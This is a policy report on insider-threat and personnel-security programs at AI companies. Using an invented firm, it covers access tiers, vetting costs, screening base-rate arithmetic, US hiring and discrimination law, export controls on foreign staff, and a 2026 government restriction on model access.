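Suppose that of the 400 people with sensitive access at the invented company, 40 control the systems that hold the weights, 120 can reach the weights but don't control those systems, and 240 can reach only the core training code. Using the asset list, the company also identifies 50 people outside the 400 whose jobs are sensitive for other reasons. Some can edit training data, some know the security designs, and some belong to the hub, which will hold private information about everyone else.

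The company can split its training code into six parts, so that each of the 240 researchers sees only the part she works on, or it can let them all keep access to all of it. If they keep full access, any one of them could give away the whole training process, so their jobs carry a greater potential for harm and belong at level 4. The definitions of levels 2, 3 and 4 in this table are the company's own, and the duties come from the draft.

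| Level | Jobs at the invented company | Duties the draft adds | Staff if the code is split | Staff if all code is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary office access | Confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 2 | Product engineers and others who use internal systems | None beyond level 1 | 850 | 850 |
| 3 | One part of the training code, training data, security designs, the hub | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on outside work | 290 | 50 |
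| 4 | The weights, or all of the training code | Acceptance of two-person approval, notice of travel | 120 | 360 |
| 5 | Control of the weight systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | 40 | 40 |

With open code, the number of people at levels 4 and 5 rises from 160 to 400. The company has to interview two and a half times as many people, along with their references, and 240 more researchers have to give notice of their travel. The company also loses more if a foreign service recruits one of its researchers. It can restrict what they see, look more closely at them, or accept the risk.

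The lowest level creates work too. Even with one check every 18 months, a company of 3,000 would have to recheck at least 2,000 people a year, about half of whom would have only ordinary office access. A company with limited money could reasonably recheck level 1 staff less often and spend the savings on the 450 people at levels 3 to 5.

The level 5 restrictions that apply after someone leaves need local legal advice. In California, they usually could not include a ban on joining a competitor, so they would be limited to confidentiality and the return of equipment.

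The draft's escort rule could also undermine the grading of jobs. Thiergart and colleagues put the whole network for developing and training protected models inside hardened areas called Red Zones, where anyone below level 5 needs a level 5 escort. If the 360 other people with sensitive access all worked there on the same day, each of the 40 custodians would have to escort nine people. The company would have to turn custodians into full-time escorts or raise most of its researchers to level 5, which would defeat the purpose of a small top group. A company that wants only the job levels can leave this rule out.

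### The cost to open research

Splitting the code avoids some of the vetting but slows the research. If each of the 240 people lost one hour a week to requesting access or repeating something another team had already tried, the company would lose the equivalent of six full-time researchers. It might lose more because researchers would know less about each other's work. A researcher who sees training fail may not learn that a colleague has just changed the data. Researchers would also miss ideas they would have had from reading another team's code, and the company can't measure that loss.

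The strictest controls would hurt some kinds of research more than others. Researchers who study the internal workings of a model need direct access to its weights. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on the systems that hold protected weights and require staff to test and cryptographically sign every program before it ran there. Even quick experiments on those systems would have to go through a formal software release process, including experiments meant to make models safer. Their draft allows faster, less formal experiments elsewhere on the protected network.

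Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at levels 4 and 5 to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because protecting insights restricts more of people's daily work. They do not judge whether the extra protection is worth it.

Their best evidence that the burden is worthwhile is how much computing power better methods save. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that obtained a year's worth of methods could match a model using about a third of the computing power. They add that some insights could make dangerous capabilities easier to develop, so a leak might also harm people outside the company.

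The figure overstates what secrecy protects, because researchers published many of the most important methods of those years. Open exchange also helped produce the gains, which is an argument for openness. The case for restrictions is strongest for the few methods that give the company's next model its advantage, while competitors still lack them.

The invented company could therefore leave most of its code open to its researchers and restrict only those methods. Each restriction should have an end date, as government classification decisions normally do, so that researchers don't spend years working around rules that protect widely known information. Restricting the security designs, by contrast, would have almost no effect on research, because few researchers need them.

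### The senior official and the hub

The minimum standards and NCSC both call for a senior official with access to the head of the organization, and NCSC adds a dedicated office to support that person. NCSC cites experience in government and industry for this advice but gives no figures. The reasoning is still sound, because the official at an AI company may have to suspend a leading researcher's access in the week before a launch. The head of research is a poor choice for the job because that person is responsible for the launch.

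Access to the chief executive is not enough when the concern is about the chief executive. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his position as head of Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets were compromised. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies should give others a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. A direct line from the senior official to a board committee would do this.

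Lists of who should be in the hub usually leave out research staff. Thiergart and colleagues want the program to coordinate information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. NCSC adds privacy staff, training staff and front-line leaders. These could include a research manager, but NCSC does not ask for one.

An AI company should include a researcher from the start, because the other members can't tell whether an odd download makes sense. A researcher who knows how training runs work might need only five minutes to explain the engineer's late-night downloads in the earlier example. The hub can describe the activity without naming the engineer, which protects her privacy and prevents the researcher's opinion of her from affecting the answer.

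Personnel staff are just as important, because their records may show early signs of trouble, such as persistent conflict with colleagues. In a passage reprinted by Thiergart and colleagues, the National Institute of Standards and Technology warns that using personnel records this way could raise serious privacy concerns and says a legal team should be involved. At the invented company, two full-time analysts might be enough, with named people from security, personnel, legal, privacy and research joining them for each case.

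### Inside or outside the security department

The simplest arrangement is to put the program in the security department. Security staff already have the computer and door logs, know how to preserve evidence and can cut off access at night. A young company may have nobody else who can do the work.

The disadvantage, as NCSC warns, is that everyone will then see it as a security program. Employees might tell the security desk about a stranger asking about model weights, but they are less likely to report that a friend on their team is drinking heavily or has fallen into debt. The program depends on hearing about such problems early.

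Having the chief security officer run the insider threat program would also weaken checks and balances. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets the chief security officer or a site security manager certify the company's own protected facilities, though it lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. One executive would then set the rules, investigate breaches and certify much of the resulting security.

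Putting human resources or the legal department in charge also has drawbacks. Human resources can arrange help for a troubled employee, but it also handles dismissals, so staff may not trust it any more than they trust security. A legal department is good at limiting the use of private records but may treat each case mainly as a potential lawsuit.

For a company of 3,000 people, the best arrangement is probably a small office under an executive with no direct stake in the outcome, such as the chief operating officer, with investigators on loan from security. The office would decide what a case needs, and security could still cut off access in an emergency. A start-up of 50 can reasonably leave the work with security and move it later.

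### What AI companies do now

AI companies are hiring quickly for this work. Ma cites figures that Reuters compiled using data from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforces. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people that year for counterintelligence functions, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most salaries for such roles range from $200,000 to $500,000. The figures count hires, not team size, and some of these people may work on outside attackers rather than insiders.

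The president of a security firm told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply. A smaller company may have to train its own analysts, which could work well because a hub needs people who understand employment law and research as well as espionage.

Companies are also dividing up their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and separates private meeting rooms from public ones. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This compartmentalization by location reduces what people overhear or see on a screen, but it does not stop someone who is authorized to enter.

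Some AI companies have brought in former intelligence officials as senior advisers or board members. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board in 2024. These former officials can tell a company how foreign intelligence services operate, but an advisory council does not run an insider threat program, so the company still needs a senior official to run it.

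According to Constantin, Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff, and says it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The job title avoids the words "insider threat", as NCSC suggests a company may do. But employees will notice where the new staff came from, and if a company hires many former intelligence officers, its program may look like a security program whichever department runs it.

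In the filing for its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, Constantin reports. Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how often this happens. But Anthropic also wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it, and that it expected this to continue. Job grades and turnstiles offer little protection against such applicants, because the company would issue them badges if it hired them.

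## Vetting applicants and staff without government powers

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and reliability before granting access, and again afterwards. A private company faces two problems that call for different checks. Some applicants use false identities. Others use their real identities and mean no harm when they join, but someone later recruits or pressures them. Anthropic warned investors about both problems in its share-sale filing.

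### Applicants with false identities

Amazon has the clearest figures on false applicants. Its security team has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there, roughly double the total a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*, put the total at more than 1,800 since April 2024. If both figures are from the same running count, Amazon flagged about 2,100 attempts in the latest year.

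These are suspected cases, so the count would also rise if Amazon got better at spotting them, and it leaves out anyone Amazon missed. *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports that figure from a start-up, Endorsed. A suspicious pattern doesn't confirm that an applicant is an operative, and the figure may not apply to research jobs, where candidates usually have published work and former colleagues who know them.

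*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how North Korean operatives have obtained US IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some rely on a "laptop farm", a US address where an accomplice keeps company computers running so that the worker appears to log in from inside the country. An Amazon security executive told DiMolfetta that applicants now also use AI to make false work histories harder to spot.

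A standard background check can miss a stolen identity entirely, because it returns the real owner's clean record. The company has to establish that the record belongs to the applicant. Amazon uses an AI model to look for links to nearly 200 high-risk institutions, anomalies across applications, and locations that don't match, and staff then review what it finds. Without such a model, a smaller company can still meet finalists in person, compare each face with an identity document, call former employers on phone numbers it found itself, and hand over the laptop at the office. For the invented company's 400 sensitive jobs, these steps would cost little beyond airfare.

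### Employees who change after they join

None of those checks would have stopped Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked under his own name. A jury convicted him on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages, including designs for Google's AI chips. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, discusses his case alongside that of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company. In 2011, its largest customer, a Chinese wind turbine maker, recruited one of the company's employees to hand over source code. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage.

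The useful measures for this kind of problem come after hiring. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) calls measures such as continuous monitoring and aftercare "in-trust", and separates them from the checks an organization makes before it grants access. Rescreening, a conversation about money trouble and a safe way to report an approach by an outsider are also in-trust measures. Such an approach can look like an ordinary job offer. Kyzer (2026) warns in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* that foreign adversaries exploit resumes, recruiting and professional relationships to get sensitive information.

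Some people fall between the two cases. An applicant whose identity and degree are real may already have a hidden tie to a foreign government. Lyons complains that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military. An identity check won't reveal that, but government intelligence or questions about outside income might.

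### A clearance investigation step by step

RAND explains that security clearances are only for people who need access to classified information. The investigation for a clearance is much more extensive than one a company could conduct alone.

| Step | Federal clearance investigation | Private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure form | Standard Form 86 (SF-86) covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, money, drug use, mental health and police records. Lying on it is a federal crime. | The company can write its own form, but employment law rules out some questions. Lying can cost someone the job. |
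| Record checks | Investigators search criminal, court, credit and intelligence records. | The company can check courts, schools, past employers and government sanctions lists, and sometimes credit. It cannot search intelligence files. |
| Interviews | Investigators question the applicant and, for higher clearances, people who know the applicant. | The company can interview the applicant and anyone willing to talk. |
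| Lie detector | Some agencies require a test, mainly in intelligence work. | Federal law bans it in almost all private hiring. |
| Decision | Trained officials apply 13 published guidelines, and the applicant can appeal. | The company sets its own criteria and may offer no appeal. |
| After access | Automated checks look for new arrests, debts and other changes. | The company can repeat its checks, usually with the employee's permission. |

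The decision step, which officials call adjudication, is the easiest for a company to copy. The government's 13 guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. They list facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it, so an applicant with large debts can still pass if she is keeping to a repayment plan. Without written guidelines, a company's managers are likely to judge the same debt differently.

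Record checks are much harder for a company to reproduce. Gekker and colleagues write that commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, and cannot identify vulnerability to blackmail, troubling contacts with foreign intelligence, or susceptibility to coercion. A company could learn something about a candidate's vulnerability to blackmail or coercion from a careful interview, but it has almost no way to learn that a candidate's former colleague works for a foreign intelligence service.

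### What US law allows

The main federal law on background reports is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers much more than credit. When a company buys a report on someone from an outside firm, it must tell the person in a separate document and get written permission. Before the company rejects someone because of the report, it must send that person a copy and a summary of their rights. The act also keeps most negative information older than seven years out of reports, but this limit doesn't apply to criminal convictions or to jobs paying $75,000 or more, and most AI research jobs pay far more than that.

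The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie-detector test. A company investigating a specific loss, such as one from industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to what was lost and the company reasonably suspects them. The employee can refuse, and the company cannot punish them for the result or the refusal alone. The act also lets the federal government test the staff of some defense and intelligence contractors, so employees working on a classified contract may face polygraphs.

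State law adds more limits, and California matters most because so many AI companies have their headquarters there. California employers generally cannot ask about arrests that did not lead to a conviction, or about past cannabis use. They must make a conditional job offer before asking about criminal history. They may use credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets, so the invented company could probably check the credit of its 400 staff in sensitive jobs but not of its receptionists. Illinois requires written consent before a company scans someone's face, which affects automated identity checks.

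Of California's laws, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) worries security specialists most. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization and let the person request a copy of the report. Lyons argues that the law in effect prevents checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He wants Congress to override the law.

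His argument has some force if the report contains a secret warning from an intelligence agency, but most private reports draw instead on court records, company registers and social media. The most common danger with these is that the investigator has confused two people with the same name, a mistake the candidate is best placed to notice. The law's disclosure rules also make an exception when an employer suspects an employee of wrongdoing, so the company doesn't have to alert that employee.

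### The "Private SF-86"

Thiergart and colleagues try to reproduce as much of a government clearance as these laws allow. Their draft gives all staff a disclosure form called the "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's, and the company checks the answers against sources that a private employer can lawfully use.

The draft calls for rescreening every 13 to 18 months, plus a new check when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up a worrying event. These triggers matter more than the exact interval, because federal continuous vetting can pick up an arrest or a new debt much sooner than a scheduled rescreening.

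The draft adds interviews about character and reliability at the top two levels, which are practical to carry out. At the invented company, 160 people would need them if the company split its training code. Interviewing each person and three of their references would require 640 interviews. At half a day each, that is 320 working days, or about a year and a half of one investigator's time.

Giving the long form to everyone is harder to justify. If it took four hours, the 3,000 staff would spend 12,000 hours on it, about six people's work for a year. The company would also hold intimate files on 1,700 people who have only ordinary office access, and it would have to cut some questions that the government can ask. For example, federal disability law bars medical questions before a job offer and restricts them afterwards, so the company could not use the mental health section unchanged.

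Just Security proposes a more selective version. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government lists. Staff who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous capabilities, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would be subject to the detailed questionnaire, the adapted federal guidelines and continuous vetting. This fits the invented company better because the burden falls mostly on the 40 people who could do the most damage.

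Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even their own version is enough, calling private vetting "inherently limited" and listing its adequacy as an open question. Companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal authority to counter the attackers described in the draft. They also leave open how to screen people to the same standard in foreign offices, where records may differ or be unavailable. Partly because of these limits, the draft requires two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, so a spy who passes the vetting would still need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

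### The arithmetic of rare spies

The main difficulty is that spies are rare, which better questions and more records would not change. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, illustrated the problem in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. In its hypothetical example, 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, all take a fairly accurate polygraph test. The examiners can set the test to catch most of the spies or to clear most of the innocent employees.

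| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

When the test is set to catch most spies, 1,606 people fail, and only eight of them, or about one in 200, are spies. At the other setting, few innocent people fail, but the agency clears eight of the ten spies.

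The same calculation works for any screening test. Let *p* be the share of spies in the group, *s* the chance that the test flags a spy, and *f* the chance that it flags an innocent person. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the first column of the table, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16. Because *p* is so small, flagged innocent people far outnumber flagged spies in the formula's denominator. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the test could flag only eight of the 9,990 innocent employees, 200 times fewer than it does.

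Suppose one of the 400 people with sensitive access at the invented company is a spy, and the company screens all of them with a test this good. The test would flag about 64 innocent people and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the spy. If the company dismissed everyone who failed, it would lose about 16% of its staff with sensitive access. A private company can't use a polygraph for this, but the same arithmetic applies to credit checks, questionnaires and computer-generated risk scores, and nobody has shown that these are more accurate at finding spies.

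Adding a second test helps less than it seems, because real checks are rarely independent. If the second test were as accurate as the first and completely independent of it, the 1,606 people who failed the first would shrink to about 262, including six spies. But an innocent researcher with parents abroad will probably be flagged for foreign contacts, foreign travel and money transfers, all because of where the parents live.

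The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It acknowledged that the tests might deter some people and draw confessions from others. Vetting in general can have the same benefits, since a spy may choose an easier target. But a flag from a screening test should always lead to an inexpensive, discreet follow-up check before anyone is dismissed.

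The arithmetic also means that a low number of flagged individuals at a company is weak evidence of safety by itself. The second column of the table has very few flags and eight undetected spies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats a low number as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong, but it concedes that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are difficult to catch.

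Screening works much better against false identities, because they are more common. If Endorsed's figure were right and half the applicants for a remote job used false identities, the same test would be correct about five of every six people it flagged. The company can also usually settle the matter by asking the applicant to bring a passport to the office. It has no similar check for an engineer who might be talking to a foreign intelligence service.

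### Speed, and what applicants go through

Thorough vetting takes time that AI companies may not have. In early 2025 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most clearance investigations, took an average of about eight months to complete the fastest 90% of its Top Secret cases. In June 2026 the agency said AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described a system that makes "little tiny decisions" and then brings them to a person. Applicants still have to fill in the form, meet an investigator and wait for a decision, so the whole process will shorten by less than the checks do.

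AI companies don't publish comparable figures for hiring. A technology company can often make an offer within a month or two of the first interview, and a commercial background check usually adds no more than a couple of weeks. A researcher with several offers is unlikely to wait eight months for another.

If the invented company hired 60 people a year into its top two levels and each waited eight months for a decision, about 40 would be waiting at any time. With a three-week private check, three or four would be. The company could give 40 new hires other work for a while, but they would be among its most expensive employees.

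In *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) found that federal vetting can be "confusing, time-consuming, and discouraging" for qualified applicants. Official information is often unclear, inconsistent or hard to find, so some people turn to unreliable sources. Applicants struggle most with completing the questionnaires, finding accurate information, arranging interviews and tracking their progress. For many, the investigator represents the whole process, and a bad meeting leaves a lasting impression.

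Walsh and colleagues drew on earlier RAND research, interviews with government vetting experts and listening sessions with industry, so their study is better evidence of where the process goes wrong than of how many good candidates it drives away. They recommend treating vetting as part of recruitment as well as security, with plain instructions, simpler forms and regular updates. They expect people who trust the process to be more willing to share information. An employer that cannot compel answers depends on that willingness more than the government does.

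An AI company can copy these improvements cheaply by publishing its criteria, explaining why it asks each question, giving every candidate a named contact and promising a decision by a set date. A candidate who knows that an old debt won't automatically disqualify her is more likely to mention it.

Organizations usually handle vetting delays by granting provisional access. Federal agencies grant interim clearances after some initial checks, and Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access if the company adds compensating controls. At the invented company, a new researcher might start with access to one part of the training code and no access to weights. Large downloads would need a colleague's approval, and access would end on a set date unless the vetting was complete.

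Whether provisional access is sensible depends on what the person could take before vetting is finished. The company can cancel a login, but it can't take back a training method that a new researcher has learned. It could therefore allow provisional access to ordinary code, delay access to its few most valuable methods, and make the 40 people who control the weight systems wait for full vetting. Everyone should prove their identity before getting any access, since that takes a day and screens out people applying under false identities.

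### What government help could add

The most valuable form of the vetting help mentioned in Memorandum 11 would be a search of records that companies cannot see, such as intelligence reports and immigration files. If a candidate for one of the 40 most sensitive jobs has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, the government may be the only body able to know.

Warnings from the government would also be useful. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the NSA's AI Security Center work with CISA and the intelligence agencies to give AI companies unclassified information about the tactics states use against their staff. A warning about a specific person could also greatly narrow a company's search for spies. If one in four such warnings were right, an employee named in one would have a 25% chance of being a spy. Without the warning, and with one spy among the 400, each of them would have a 0.25%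 chance.

The government could also adjudicate, with officials assessing the person and telling the company whether to grant access. Just Security favors keeping sensitive intelligence with the government and giving the company only a recommendation. This would reduce the conflict with ICRAA, because the company would hold no secret report to disclose. Just Security would also accept a narrow federal override of state procedures for defined sensitive AI jobs, leaving the protections in place for everyone else.

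Support for clearance-like schemes comes mostly from people with a background in security. Gekker and colleagues set out two versions. The government could extend its clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run only parts of that process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The second is more realistic for commercial work because it doesn't depend on anyone needing classified information.

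The agenda reflects the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. They ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but left them out of their ten most important priorities. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could benefit Irregular, but background checks are not among those it lists.

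Lyons goes further, calling for mandatory counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient. He also wants the federal government to authorize technology companies to check their own employees for foreign influence. Some of his former colleagues in government share his concern, though not his proposals. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials urged the House Intelligence Committee in July to devote more intelligence resources to protecting AI companies. The White House has directed agencies to help, but it has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its orders on quantum technology.

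### Cost, privacy and influence over hiring

Gekker and colleagues expect companies to need dedicated security officers and, in many cases, outside firms. For a leading AI company, the expense is probably the smallest objection, and the effect on research would be a bigger problem. They acknowledge that overly restrictive personnel security can slow work, create single points of failure and make a company less attractive to the people it most wants to hire. These problems would be worse for a start-up, which has fewer people to cover for someone waiting for a decision.

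Privacy is a stronger objection. A vetting file lists a person's debts, relatives, foreign friends and past mistakes, all of which a foreign recruiter would want to know. Governments have not kept such files safe. Hackers stole data on thousands of FBI employees, including new hires and people in sensitive roles (Sherman, 2026, *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*). In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed the theft of background investigation records on 21.5 million people. An AI company that collected 3,000 long disclosure forms would create a similar target. It could reduce the risk by using the form only for its most sensitive jobs, recording the outcome and date, and deleting the answers once the law allows.

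The most serious objection is that agencies would gain power over private hiring. In practice, most companies would treat a negative recommendation as a veto, because a company that ignored one and later had its model weights stolen would struggle to justify that decision to its board, its investors and the government. An agency could then influence who builds the country's most advanced AI without giving its reasons publicly. The same agencies may also buy the company's models or want early access to them, which would give them interests in the company beyond its security.

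A federal employee who loses a clearance normally gets a statement of reasons and a chance to appeal. An AI researcher turned down for a job after a secret check might get neither. Any arrangement should at least give the researcher an independent reviewer who can see the classified evidence. Mistakes would hurt people with family abroad most, because they have more foreign contacts to explain and the records that could clear them are often in another country.

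## Employing foreign nationals in sensitive posts

The US government grants security clearances only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions, while AI companies depend on researchers from around the world. A company that copied this rule would also face a legal problem, because the law treats a citizens-only rule very differently when a company chooses it than when the government imposes it.

### How many AI researchers are foreign

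AI companies don't publish how many of their staff are foreign nationals, and the available figures don't measure this directly. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes naturalized citizens, who can hold clearances, and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who are foreign nationals must be lower, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

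Just Security reports that MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions. That figure presumably describes only the small elite in its sample, since most AI engineers who train in China work there. MacroPolo sorted people by where they went to college, and some of them have since become US citizens. Its sample also leaves out the many researchers at AI companies who no longer publish.

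National Science Foundation surveys come closer to measuring legal status. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, and China and India are their most common home countries. The figure covers new graduates across the whole field, so it describes AI companies' recruiting pool better than their current staff.

For the examples that follow, suppose that 160 of the invented company's 400 staff with sensitive access are foreign nationals. Fifty are permanent residents and 110 hold visas. Sixty of the 160 are citizens of countries that US counterintelligence officials consider high-risk.

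### What discrimination law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin, meaning the country that a person or her ancestors came from. It protects both citizens and visa holders, and it covers hiring, assignments and promotions. If the invented company kept a naturalized citizen off its weight systems because she was born in China, it would break this law.

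Title VII does not directly forbid employers from requiring citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an employer may refuse to hire non-citizens unless the refusal has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A rule against citizens of one country would be much harder to defend than a rule against all non-citizens, because it singles out people from one place. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop pursuing most cases based only on a rule's effects, but employees can still bring such cases themselves.

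Congress dealt with citizenship separately in 1986. A provision of immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, bars employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they recruit, hire or fire. It protects only these groups:

- US citizens and nationals
- permanent residents, except those who fail to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible
- refugees and people with asylum

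This provision does not protect a researcher on an H-1B, the most common work visa for skilled staff, from citizenship discrimination. The company may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but this helps it very little because candidates for senior research posts in this field rarely have the same skills.

Visa holders may have another remedy in California. Section 1981, an 1866 civil rights law, gives everyone the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts. In 2024, a US citizen sued Meta for allegedly preferring visa holders, and the federal appeals court for the western states held that the law covers hiring discrimination based on citizenship. The same court had earlier held that the law protects non-citizens too. Some courts elsewhere disagree. Section 1981 has no cap on damages, while Title VII limits compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000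 per person at the largest employers.

### The exceptions, and whether guidance fits them

Both main statutes make exceptions for government requirements. Title VII lets an employer refuse a job to someone who has not met a national security requirement set for that job by a security program under a statute or executive order. Section 1324b lets an employer discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General decides that doing so is essential for business with a government agency.

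A company that adopts voluntary guidance does not qualify for either exception. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center advises checking a candidate's nationality, but it does not say to reject anyone because of it, and a company could legally ignore the guidance if it did. The same is true of the draft SL5 standard. If an executive told a rejected candidate that "we follow the government's insider threat model," a court would judge that model as the company's own policy.

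Memorandum 11 is a closer case because a president signed it, but it directs agencies, and company participation is voluntary. Suppose an agency offered the invented company a partnership on condition that all 40 of its weight custodians be citizens. The company could argue that the agreement was a government contract that required citizenship. A court might answer that the company had volunteered for the requirement, or that an agreement to cooperate was not the kind of contract Congress meant. Because the question is open, a company should get the agency's legal basis in writing before it reassigns anyone.

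A classified contract lets the company require citizenship, but only for jobs that need clearances. If 60 people work on such a contract, the company can require citizenship for those 60 posts, but the contract doesn't permit it to do so for the other 340 or more sensitive jobs.

Companies have got into legal trouble by reading security rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding foreign passports from permanent residents for export compliance. The department sued SpaceX the same year, accusing it of turning away refugees and people granted asylum, then dropped the case in 2025. Enforcement varies with the administration, so a company that plans around the current one may still face legal action under the next.

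### Deemed exports

Export law gives companies a legal reason to treat some staff differently. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Explaining a controlled technique aloud in a meeting counts as a release, even if no file is shared.

"Foreign person" is a narrower term here than "foreign national". It excludes permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, so it would cover only the 110 visa holders at the invented company. The Commerce Department, which regulates exports of civilian technology, goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an engineer who was born in Iran and became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Under the State Department's separate rules for weapons technology, the International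 Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), earlier citizenships also count.

Much of an AI researcher's daily work requires no export license. But Just Security points out that a powerful internal model can generate controlled information on demand. A foreign tester who asks an unreleased model for help with a biological weapon, to find out how dangerous the model is, might receive controlled technical data in reply. The company would then have exported that data to the tester's country, even though no one opened a restricted file.

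Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have handled deemed exports for decades through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An insider threat program would already supply most of these, so the plan and the program can share staff and records. Their purposes should stay separate, because the plan is for determining whether the law permits a release, not whether a person might cause harm, which is the concern of the insider threat program.

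If a foreign national's job involves controlled technology, the company may need a license. Each application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions let companies release certain technology to citizens of partner countries without a license, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, who make up the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. Under ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese citizens. A company may therefore have to keep them off certain weapons-related tests while letting them use its models for everything else.

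That restriction covers a few tasks, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of law to restrict access to entire models.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Some officials had already wanted to go further. The administration had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from their companies' most advanced models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, cited by Just Security. The industry objected, and the president left the idea out of his June 2 executive order on AI security.

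Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered the company's own foreign staff, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained. The company switched off both models for every customer because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

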